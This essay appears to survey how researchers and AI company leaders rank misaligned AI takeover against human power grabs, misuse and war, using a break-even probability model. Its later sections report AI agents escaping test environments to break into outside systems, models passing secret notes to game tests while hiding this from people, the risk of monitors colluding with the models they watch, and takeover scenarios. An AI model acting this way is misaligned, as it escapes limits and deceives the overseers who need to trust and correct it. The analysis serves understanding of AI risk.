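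Some humans might even choose human extinction. Davidson notes that some people may not object to extinction in itself, and cites Critch, who calls several such views "successionism". A ruler who thought AI deserved to inherit the world could use obedient AI to replace humanity. This human power grab would have the death toll people usually expect from a misaligned takeover.

A more hopeful reply is that a dictator's cruelty might not reach very far. One reader expected that places the dictator sees directly would be bad, places in easy contact with him would be somewhat better, and most of the universe would be pretty good, because few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies. A critic answered that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone should live. A ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible might also send machines to gather all the matter within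 reach, and would have no reason to leave any to settlers.

Whether a ruler would share depends partly on how quickly a person's selfish desires are satisfied. One commenter discussing an essay by Soares predicted that they would satisfy their own selfish desires almost immediately and leave the rest of the universe's resources for others. If most people are like that, even a fairly selfish ruler might give nearly everything away. But a reader of Davidson's note observed that people in rich countries keep wanting more and now consider air conditioning a necessity. If each extra star gave a ruler a little more satisfaction, he might keep them all. Historical dictators can't settle this, since none had close to unlimited wealth.

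### Would an AI spare anyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Christiano disputed this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Combined with the 22% chance of takeover he had given that April, this implies an 11% chance of an AI takeover that kills billions.

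Christiano's reason is that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them, and AI might too. It wouldn't need to care much, because sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. If it controlled a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of those stars would still be 100 million.

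As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's reply is that human kindness came from a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, lived mostly among relatives and allies, and used empathy to guess what others would do. Evolved aliens might have gone through something similar, but an AI in training does not. Christiano finds this unconvincing because he thinks it only shows that people shouldn't infer much from the human case. To conclude that AI has almost no chance of being kind, Yudkowsky also has to assume that kindness is a very strange thing for a mind to have.

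Soares doubted that even humans have the sort of kindness Christiano described. He said that if he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for five dollars, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money helping them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared about humans in that way might change them into something they would hate to become. Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help some creatures would ask them first, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and not murder them.

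Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of human cruelty, such as enjoying power over others. The commenter thought death might be better than living under such an AI. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways they wouldn't like. He was only rejecting the idea that it would care so little about them that it would use them for their atoms.

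The two sides argue mainly about deaths and the treatment of survivors. An AI that spent a trillionth of the universe's resources on humans could save everyone alive, but long-run value would depend almost entirely on what it did with the rest. Someone could therefore accept everything Christiano says about survival and still agree with Soares that an AI takeover would destroy almost everything of value.

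### What would the rest of the universe be worth?

Soares judges outcomes by long-run value. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), he sorts possible futures into seven groups. The best achieve at least 95% of the value the future could have, and the worst are about as bad as physics allows. The "Unconscious Meh" group falls between them and contains futures with little or no conscious experience. His example is a universe full of tiny, pointless molecular shapes, and he expects a misaligned superintelligence to produce something like it.

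He would welcome strange new minds, including artificial ones, and a future that looks alien to people now, so a wish to preserve today's human values isn't why he expects this. He thinks AI training has much less in common with human evolution than alien evolution would, so a trained AI would probably share fewer values with people than a randomly chosen alien species would. He also suspects that consciousness was a lucky accident of human history. He gave about 90% odds that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

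If Soares is right, *s* can hardly be above 1 when measured by long-run value, because an AI takeover would leave a future worth nothing. A human ruler could do more harm only by making a future worse than an empty universe, for instance by creating enormous numbers of suffering minds. A dictator who was only selfish or wasteful would still do less harm than the AI. Davidson's view requires an AI takeover to leave something of value.

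Soares has some sympathy for the fear of bad human rule, though. He is fairly optimistic about a future where humanity goes on forever without superintelligence, as long as people can always leave and try a new kind of society elsewhere. If they can't, he sees a big chance that they get stuck in a bad system and never make good use of the stars. A dictator with obedient AI might well be able to stop anyone from leaving.

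In a 2018 essay on the long-run value of unaligned AI, Christiano suggested that an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want could still have aims they would admire. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis of the essay, describes such an AI as valuable "by its own and even by our lights". Christiano doesn't think people should welcome just any AI successor, because it might be more like a company that maximises its profits forever than like their child. A better candidate might be an AI from a simulated civilisation, because its values would have developed somewhat as human values did. This partly fits Soares's guess about aliens, since both researchers expect more from minds with a history like humanity's.

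In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett suggests that many people expect unaligned AI to create a worthless future because they picture an AI obsessed with paperclips. He judges the question from three moral perspectives, which are close to the three measures. If the goal is the total welfare of all minds, he is unsure whether unaligned AI would do worse than humans, partly because nobody knows which of them would create more conscious beings. If the goal is to preserve the human species or benefit the people alive today, he thinks alignment research is clearly valuable. A critic in the comments expected humans to become more altruistic if they thought hard about their values, but conceded that none of these objections made a clear and strong case against unaligned AI.

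Humans might lose most of the future's value even without a tyrant. William MacAskill, who works at Forethought with Davidson, argues in his *Better Futures* essays (2025) that humanity could survive and still fall far short of what it could achieve. Greenblatt puts the chance of misaligned takeover at 35%, and the middle of his range for a broadly democratic world is 15% of its potential. If a takeover leaves nothing of value and nothing else goes wrong, preventing every misaligned takeover would add about 5 percentage points of value, while making every surviving world as good as possible would add about 55.

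If anything, that calculation makes a dictator and a misaligned AI more alike in long-run value, but it doesn't show that the dictator would be worse. When a democratic world achieves only 15%, a dictator who achieves 5% loses two thirds of what people could expect. If an AI takeover leaves nothing, *s* is then 0.67.

### Does *s* depend on how hard alignment is?

Hubinger's answer to Davidson complicates the break-even model. He agreed that a human takeover might be worse if alignment is easy, but not if it is hard. He told Davidson that the difficulty of alignment affects both the chance of an AI takeover and how bad one would be. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to have values that lead it to take over, and those values are likely to be worse.

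The model treats *m* and *s* as separate numbers, so it can miss changes of mind that come from evidence affecting both. Suppose someone puts *g*, the chance of a power grab if AI obeys someone, at 20% and *s* at 1. They will rank the power grab first as long as *m* is below 17%. If new evidence about training raises their *m* from 10% to 15%, their ranking stays the same. But if the same evidence also convinces them that a misaligned AI would have worse aims, and *s* falls to 0.5, the break-even point drops to 9% and they will rank misalignment first.

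Someone deciding whether to do alignment research may need a higher value of *s* than someone asking which danger is worse overall. One reader pointed out that extra alignment research matters most when developers would otherwise only just fail to align an AI. A nearly aligned AI probably keeps more human values than the average misaligned AI, so a takeover by it would be less terrible than a typical AI takeover.

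The value of *s* also depends on which humans are likely to seize power. Another reader imagined AI companies that are too cautious to let a powerful model do AI research but fail to protect its weights. Whoever then took control would be a person or government able and willing to steal from a large company, and the reader expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If companies guarded the weights well, the people in control would probably be better, and a human takeover might again be less bad than an AI takeover. Better security could therefore make a human takeover both less likely and less harmful.

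## What do people who find alignment tractable fear most?

MIRI's leaders and Kokotajlo expect alignment to fail on the present course, and they rank misalignment first. The break-even model gives no reason to expect optimists to agree on a different top risk, as they should if beliefs about alignment settled the whole ranking. Strong optimism usually favors ranking a power grab above a misaligned takeover, but the model doesn't determine whether an optimist should fear a power grab more than a war or an engineered disease.

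### If AI is easy to control, who controls it?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are among the most optimistic researchers. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic. Belrose and Pope consider extinction from AI a "tail risk" but not the world's main source of danger. They might give a higher estimate for a takeover that left people alive, since the 1% covers only extinction.

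Pope bases his case on a comparison with controlling people. An employer can pay, persuade or threaten a worker, but can't see what the worker is thinking. A developer chooses an AI's training data, decides everything it sees, and sets the reward for each action. The developer can also try different prompts without the AI knowing and test the trained AI in millions of situations. After an experiment, researchers can restore the AI to exactly its earlier state and try something else. They can even alter its internal workings, which employers can't legally do to their workers. Belrose thinks these advantages would remain even if future AI looked nothing like today's language models, as long as developers could still adjust its internal workings during training.

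Yudkowsky would answer that a capable AI may behave well in all one million tests because it knows it is too weak to win. Pope doubts that training produces AIs with hidden goals of that kind.

Pope also sees a danger in this ease of control. Like Hadshar, he expects obedient AI to let people turn money directly into loyal labour, and he thinks the biggest governments and companies will be able to buy the most. A dictator could have AI read everybody's messages and decide whom to imprison. Pope thought GPT-4 was probably already good enough to read the messages, and that the main obstacle was collecting them. He suspects that societies can't recover once control becomes centralised enough.

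So for Pope, the same fact lowers *m* and raises *g*. Leike similarly wrote that an "evil version of Claude" would be fairly simple to make.

Belrose worries about what people might do to prevent a misaligned takeover. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that enforcing a worldwide pause would require global institutions so powerful that they would unacceptably raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". Belrose also argued that alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4 during a pause, and that AI might later improve more suddenly, which could concentrate immense power in one or a handful of AIs.

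Pope was more open to a pause. He thought that pausing all the leading companies equally would very likely reduce centralisation, because other developers could catch up, while pausing only half of them would probably increase it. Belrose had in mind a pause that bound the whole world, during which nobody could catch up. Even so, their advice differed strikingly for two co-authors who agree about alignment and both fear centralised control.

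Neither of them ranks misuse by criminals or terrorists first. Belrose calls it a real worry that people generally exaggerate, and supports open weights, with reservations. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable computers run and modify the model, and Belrose thinks this may make it less likely that a single AI gets far ahead of the rest.

### Barak's four graphs

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, is a more cautious optimist. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) sketches his impressions of the field without real data. The first graph shows AI's abilities growing exponentially. In the second, alignment also improves, but too slowly for the riskier jobs people are giving AI. The third shows little scheming by AI so far. In the fourth, which he calls the "worst news", society isn't ready for AI and shows no sign of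 getting ready.

Barak's optimism comes mostly from the third graph. He thinks AI has already passed the point where people can reliably supervise it at scale, yet alignment has kept improving, partly because developers can use one model to monitor another. This monitoring works only as long as the models don't collude.

Critics replied that companies train away whatever misbehaviour they can detect, so a model may look more aligned without being more aligned. Barak agrees that there is a gap between observed and actual alignment, but he doesn't think it is unlimited.

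Barak and Leike both rely on how successive models have behaved. They disagree more about what comes next. Leike wants AI to take over most alignment research, whereas Barak doesn't think the field is missing one clever idea that an AI could supply. He expects many rounds of experiments, with AI helping, and warns that companies will go on giving AI more dangerous work in the meantime. Like Barak, Belrose and Pope think developers can test and correct AI repeatedly. But their argument applies to any AI that developers can adjust from the inside, while his depends on a trend that could stop.

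Barak says "society isn't ready", meaning that governments are doing too little about biological and cyber threats and job losses, and too little to protect democracy. One of his examples is a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials whom a government could order to go after its opponents and who wouldn't leak the order or resign. He thinks this lack of preparation is perhaps the best argument for pausing AI, but he doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time well.

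He came closer to a ranking in July 2026, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentrated power and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. If AI does turn out very badly, though, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of smaller problems that make one another worse. He gives this example:

1. People blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows the building of data centres. Companies save their scarce computing power for the customers who pay most.
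2. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
3. The US government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public. Only the companies themselves and the security agencies can use the best AI.
4. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret project to build superintelligence.
5. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary military advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

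Misalignment plays only a small part in Barak's story. One or two models act without permission, which feeds rumours about how powerful the secret systems have become. The war at the end is much like the one Aschenbrenner fears most, and Barak shares his wish for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. But Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down to prevent a close race, while in Barak's story the secrecy helps start one. Their disagreement seems to depend on whether American secrecy would make China fall behind or lead it to hide its own work and speed up.

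Barak says he is "particularly concerned" about concentrated power, even though he considers the hot mess more likely. The two overlap, since the hot mess includes growing inequality and restricted access. He also thinks AI will more likely than not go fairly well.

Events have already tested his optimism about alignment. In the July essay he argues that today's models show only "bounded misalignment". By this he means that a model may cheat at its task or break rules to finish it, but doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing some unrelated aim. He concludes that a monitor with a different task has no reason to help it cheat. Within three weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported.

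Those break-ins could still count as bounded, because the models had been assigned hacking tasks. The secret notes that Patel described to Greenblatt, in which AI systems at OpenAI told one another how to do well in tests, fit Barak's view less well. The systems' aim was related to their task, as he would predict, but they were hiding their cooperation from people. If monitors began to cooperate with the models they watch, he would lose his main reason for optimism. He admits that it would then be hard even to measure how aligned a model was.

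### Optimists who reject the premise

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, isn't worried about a misaligned takeover either, but his reasons are different. He doubts that large language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, so neither Barak's graphs nor Greenblatt's complaints should affect his view much, since both concern a kind of AI that he expects other designs to replace. He thinks those designs will plan towards objectives that people set, with guardrails built in. He also denies that intelligence makes a system want to dominate anyone.

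LeCun and Belrose nevertheless both fear that a few companies will control AI. In October 2023, LeCun wrote on X that campaigns about the dangers of AI could lead to this outcome, which he considered a catastrophe. Someone could accept that warning even if they rejected everything he says about language models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. People and organisations would stay in charge, and more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI.

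This kind of optimism affects the ranking very differently from Pope's. If superintelligence is easy to control, as Pope expects, a misaligned takeover becomes less likely and a dictatorship more likely. If superintelligence never arrives, neither an AI nor a dictator can use it to dominate the world, so both dangers shrink. Both kinds of optimist might answer 1% in a survey that covered only *m*, although Pope's kind has good reason to fear governments with AI and the other kind has much less.

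### What Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg say

The heads of AI companies often talk about risk, but they rarely give probabilities and usually name several dangers without ranking them, so it is harder to tell which they fear most.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named the same two dangers for more than a year. In June 2025 he told CNN that he worried about bad actors using AI and about a lack of guardrails for autonomous systems, and he called both risks important (Shibu, 2025, *The CEO of Google's AI Initiative Is Worried About 2 Things*). When the CNN story on ABC17 News describes him as "most concerned" about misuse, it is contrasting misuse with job losses, so it doesn't show that he fears misuse more than loss of control.

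Hassabis included "rogue nations" among the bad actors in another interview, which Windows Central quotes. He repeated both categories in February 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He tends to mention bad actors first, but this is only weak evidence that he ranks them as the greater risk. He is a weaker example of an optimist than Belrose or Pope because he describes control of autonomous AI as an open technical problem.

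Sam Altman of OpenAI talks much more about concentrated power. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". It discusses new pathogens, cyberattacks and alignment further down, under the heading of resilience. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026), which Altman wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls alignment a "hard research problem" that people will need AI's help to solve. Like Leike, they treat alignment as unfinished work rather than a reason for despair.

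Altman made his clearest comparison in July. According to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, one of his biggest concerns was that a single company might control AI, not that AI would become too powerful. In September, Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman had named both losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power. On a podcast covered in November by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman again described two ways AI could go badly wrong, without ranking them. People might hand the future to AI and be unable to take it back, or one person, company or country might become far too powerful.

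Altman also argued that people who fear losing control to AI may trade a great deal of freedom for safety and so leave AI in a few hands, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), a Chinese report on an August interview. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* contrasts this view with Amodei's warnings about Anthropic's own models. Belrose had made much the same argument as Altman about a pause three years earlier.

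According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), which cites a report in The Information, Altman told his staff in October about three ways the AI race could end. He apparently favoured an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, that would audit the most powerful models before release and monitor the use of computing power worldwide. Under what he called the "Demis plan", the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that nobody had to race. Under the "Eliezer plan", which he called "terrible", one developer would build an AI that improves itself, pull ahead of its rivals and cut them off from the chips they need.

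The last of these names is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban superintelligence. It probably alludes to his example of an emergency measure, an AI that destroys the world's AI chips so that nobody can build a more dangerous one. The merger is more relevant to how researchers rank risks. It would remove the pressure to neglect safety, which should appeal to people who fear autonomous systems. But people who fear concentrated power could object to it for the same reasons Forethought gives against a single national project.

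Altman has a conflict of interest, because he is warning about a kind of company that his own could become. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) points out that OpenAI keeps its models closed, so outsiders can't inspect them. His warning could still be true, but his speeches are weaker evidence of what he believes than Pope's essays are of what Pope believes.

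Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said the least about alignment. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On 28 July 2026, Axios reported, he presented widely available superintelligence as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. His case centres on concentrated power, which suggests he fears it more than a misaligned takeover. This is an inference, because he gives no odds for such a takeover and doesn't compare the two dangers.

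Meta also has a commercial reason to take this position. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an industry body to regulate themselves, and that Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

### Does wide access spread power or weapons?

Much of the dispute among company heads is over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it, as Axios puts it. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fear a small group of gatekeepers. Amodei, who ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible abusers of AI, fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anybody can contain them.

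Altman wants some openness and some controls. OpenAI signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and its researchers also helped shape a petition for tools to slow AI development in an emergency. Signing the letter is weak evidence of how any one leader ranks the risks, since News Anyway reports that Google signed it too, despite Hassabis's worry about bad actors.

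The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that good alignment might not help. He sees the basic danger as the raw power of superintelligence, which makes dangerous technologies easier to create whether or not an AI ever goes rogue. On this view, giving everyone an obedient superintelligence would also give would-be mass murderers expert help. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work brings catastrophic abilities closer.

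In the July essay, Barak gives different answers for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies leave bugs in their software partly because programmers are expensive and customers pay for new features. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies can afford to fix the bugs too. A hospital that can't pay for overnight security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network. Barak concedes that attackers may adopt the new tools first.

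He is less sure about biology. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as knowledge, but a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update. Open models keep improving, so he expects that refusals by closed models will only delay attackers. He would use the delay to detect new viruses earlier, develop vaccines faster and screen DNA orders.

For closed models, he relies on monitoring as well as refusals. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants help from an American model. The officer might as well ask if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but asking becomes very risky if the company may notice the request and expose the whole plan.

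This is a good argument for selling access to everyone, but not for publishing the weights. Once the officer runs a copy on his own computers, no company can see what he asks. "Wide access" therefore covers two policies with quite different risks, and people can support one without supporting the other.

Open weights have become harder to avoid. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Axios says it performs as well as the best models. American companies can't contain an ability that a Chinese competitor has made freely available, though they can still limit access to whatever their own models do better.

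The year's cyber incidents count against both sides. According to Infobae, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as well as Australian government networks and RubyGems, a library of software packages, without being explicitly told to. The defences failed, which should worry anyone who expects defenders to be ahead already. But these were failures of control rather than misuse, since no criminal had asked for the attacks. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developers were using the models themselves, so keeping the models from the public wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. The incidents don't show how well an organisation would defend itself with equally good AI.

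The evidence on biological weapons is even less conclusive, since older studies and newer reports from AI companies conflict. Criminals already misuse AI, for instance by cloning people's voices for scams, but we can infer little from such scams about the chance of an engineered pandemic.

Without better evidence, people who agree on how hard alignment is can still reasonably disagree about whether wide access to AI is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the best AI within a few companies and agencies leaves a 10% chance of a power grab and a 1% chance of a biological attack that kills many millions. Wide access would cut the chance of a power grab to 5%. If the two disasters are equally bad, wide access is safer as long as the chance of an attack stays below 6%. Someone who thinks the attack would be only a fifth as bad, because the survivors could rebuild a free society,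 could accept a chance of up to 26%.

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak observes that AI systems are growing bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, unlike the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread to more people. A citizen with a copy of a model and one computer can't match a government that runs a million copies. If computing power matters more than access to a model, publishing its weights might do little to prevent a dictatorship and still help a terrorist.

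In his July essay, Barak argues that if intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have far more computing power than bad ones, the good actors should be able to defeat most attacks. But the same advantage would also protect a government that had decided to stop holding elections.

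## Do the stated reasons really drive the rankings?

When people name a crux, they predict how they would react if they changed their minds. Kokotajlo, for example, says he would still want to stop any company or president from getting far ahead even if AI turned out to be easy to control. He may well be right, but he has never been in that position. People who have changed their minds about alignment are better evidence, because we can check whether their risk rankings changed too.

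### Dalrymple's five dangers

David Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that his probability of doom had fallen from 70-something percent in 2022 to less than 5%. According to Transformer, he announced much of the drop in January 2026, when he cut his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Dalrymple's old pessimism came largely from AlphaGo Zero, an AI that learned Go without studying human games and beat a version that had studied them. He concluded that an AI could become dangerously capable without picking up any human values. Language models start from human writing instead, and in 2025 he began to find their answers to his philosophical questions wise. He also cites experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began praising Hitler. He argues that if bad habits spread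 like that, good ones should too.

He now divides his 5% into five dangers of about 1% each:

- He is wrong about AI becoming wise.
- Machines outcompete people for land, for instance because solar farms replace the farms that grow food.
- Someone uses AI to make a disease that kills everyone.
- A country strikes first with an AI weapon and finds that its enemy has one just as good.
- Two powerful coalitions, both mostly well-meaning but oddly violent, go to war.

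Only the first is clearly a failure of alignment. Dalrymple didn't break down his earlier total, but in his 2022 research plan he treated advanced AI rather like uranium, as something dangerous that people must contain, so he presumably ranked misaligned AI first. His ranking changed along with his view of alignment. He now ranks misaligned AI level with four other dangers, but none has moved ahead of it.

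Dalrymple doesn't list dictatorship, although in the break-even model someone with *m* at 1% should rank a power grab first if *g* is just over 1% and the two are equally bad. He may have left it out because he was mostly listing ways for humanity to die, and a dictatorship can leave people alive. Another possible reason is that he doesn't want AI to be fully obedient. He thinks today's models are already better than the average person at judging what they should do, and that developers should let them refuse to do harm. So while Pope thinks progress on alignment makes tyranny easier because the AI obeys, on Dalrymple's view it could make tyranny harder because the AI refuses.

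His low total also depends on his values. He considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. Writing as davidad in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he says it would be a mistake to keep most of the distant future under human control. Someone who shared all his forecasts but considered a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe would report a probability of doom close to 100%.

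Dalrymple's political views changed at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of his optimism about alignment. In 2023 he strongly supported international governance of AI. He has since lost hope of slowing the most advanced AI, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips and open models keep improving. But he also says the chance of a deal disappeared because alignment was going well, which gives each country less reason to fear its own AI and more reason to fear that a rival will secretly break the agreement. So his optimism about alignment may have changed his politics as well.

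It also changed his advice. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, another exchange from January, he argued that stopping at the current level of AI would probably go badly because people could already misuse it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would rather let AI improve itself, since he expects self-improvement to make it wiser.

Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in that exchange, doubted this evidence. Alfour found Claude very deceptive and argued that anyone who talks to language models for long enough will start to think like them. Dalrymple admitted that he would have avoided the models if he had cared only about keeping his judgment sound, and he later warned podcast listeners not to adopt his view just because he was convinced. As a child, he had believed that superintelligent machines would be wise, so his experience with the models revived an old belief. Someone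 without that history might have needed much stronger evidence.

Dalrymple's account of Andrew Critch allows a rough comparison. He says that both their estimates were in the 70s in 2022 and that Critch's has since fallen too, though not nearly as far. He says Critch now worries mostly that humans will fail to coordinate. That would fit Critch's stories about competing companies, since easier alignment would remove less of that danger. But this is a friend's summary of Critch's views, and Dalrymple was reluctant to put a number on them.

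### Garriga-Alonso's unranked list

Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* in or before November 2025, shortly before he quit his safety job. In it, he said he was "fairly convinced" that current methods would probably be enough.

Part of Garriga-Alonso's argument concerns an experiment by Apollo Research in which an AI trader receives an illegal tip, faces pressure from its managers, and trades on the tip. Many people took this as a sign of misalignment, but Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had reasonably guessed that its managers wanted the trade and preferred not to know about it. When the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, the model almost never did it. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who used a lie detector to train a model and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the model didn't simply learn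 to fool the detector.

He then listed, "in no particular order", problems that people could turn to next, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, economic pressures that destroy everything people value, and making sure "nobody becomes God-Emperor Forever". So he ranked misalignment lower without naming a new top risk, much as Dalrymple did.

Garriga-Alonso left alignment research. Dalrymple called the remaining 5–8% unacceptable. He left his government post in April 2026 but still works on shaping AI's values, mostly by experimenting with the standing instructions people give to models. Leike, who also became more optimistic during 2025, stayed in alignment research too. Greater optimism about alignment lowered misalignment in two of these researchers' rankings, but it was a poor guide to what any of the three would work on.

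### Did the 2026 incidents push anyone the other way?

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's models as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

It also says that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic had likewise switched off its models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and that badly configured test environments contributed to its incidents. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares this to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags. The reduced safeguards are a good reason not to infer from these incidents how often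 released products will do such things. But seatbelts only limit the damage once a car has crashed, and the incidents still show what the agents attempted with fewer safeguards, which is at least some evidence about their alignment.

Researchers who already feared a takeover found the incidents alarming. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). But Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts were less alarmed and thought the incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

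Such disagreements can change a ranking. Karl, from the invented example, puts *m* at 20% and ranks a power grab first as long as *m* stays below 23%. He must judge how much more likely the incidents were in a world heading for misaligned takeover than in one that isn't. If they were twice as likely, his *m* should rise to 33%, and he should rank misalignment first. If almost any AI would behave this way with its safeguards reduced, the incidents might have been only 1.1 times as likely. His *m* would then rise to only 22%, so his ranking would stay the same.

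It is harder to find a real researcher whose ranking changed. Evan Hubinger caused an uproar in September by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. The new figure doesn't show that he became more pessimistic, because it covers a narrower event than his older odds for three routes to catastrophe, which add up to roughly a third. He had already been very worried for years.

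In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His 22% estimate from 2023 had no such condition, so the two figures don't show whether his overall estimate rose.

The kind of takeover he describes has changed more clearly. In 2019 he called the surprise takeover a stereotype. He now expects AI research to speed up greatly within a year or two, and warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. His change fits the crux he named years earlier, the speed of AI progress. At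 least in Wiblin's summary of the lectures, he still hasn't said whether he fears misalignment more than a dictatorship.

DT Next's *Loss of control* contains the clearest change of priority. Its writer, a journalist, met Nate Soares in May and decided not to cover his warnings because unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. After the incidents, the writer took up the subject, which is a change in coverage and perhaps also in what the writer fears. Another journalist, Franzen (2026), still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, as he explains in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

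The incidents also changed how some people saw the companies. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a new fear of AI and amazement at how little OpenAI seemed to know about its own agents. A person can raise *m* for either reason. Someone who trusts the companies less might also raise *g*, since careless managers may be as bad at stopping a plotter as at stopping an AI.

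Dalrymple said in his interview that a big warning shot, something "genuinely different from misuse", might make people decide they had been wrong to become more optimistic, though he thought this unlikely. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over its race to build more powerful AI, considers the July attack such a warning and thinks it has made a slowdown agreement between American companies more likely. Dalrymple gave his interview before the attack became public, so it doesn't show whether he agrees.

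### Jobs, skills, money and audiences

Even when a ranking changes together with a belief, the belief may not be the cause. At least five other things could influence what people say about AI risks, and each suggests a different test:

| Possible influence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Employer and role | Whether the ranking changes when the person changes jobs |
| Comparative advantage | Whether the person recommends different work to people with different skills |
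| Neglect | Whether the person moves on once many others take up the problem |
| Financial interest | Whether the person defends views that would cost them money |
| Intended audience | Whether the person gives different rankings to different listeners |

There is little evidence about whether employers influence researchers' rankings. Leike kept the same priorities when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he also kept much the same role. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September and still argues that companies should probably slow down, which would be surprising if his position controlled his opinions. Separating a job's influence from that of belief would require a full ranking from before a move and another from after it, and neither man seems to have published both.

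A job can also change someone's beliefs by showing them new facts. Aschenbrenner writes that he used to oppose heavy government involvement in technology, including AI, until he joined an AI lab. In his case, the job and the beliefs are not competing explanations.

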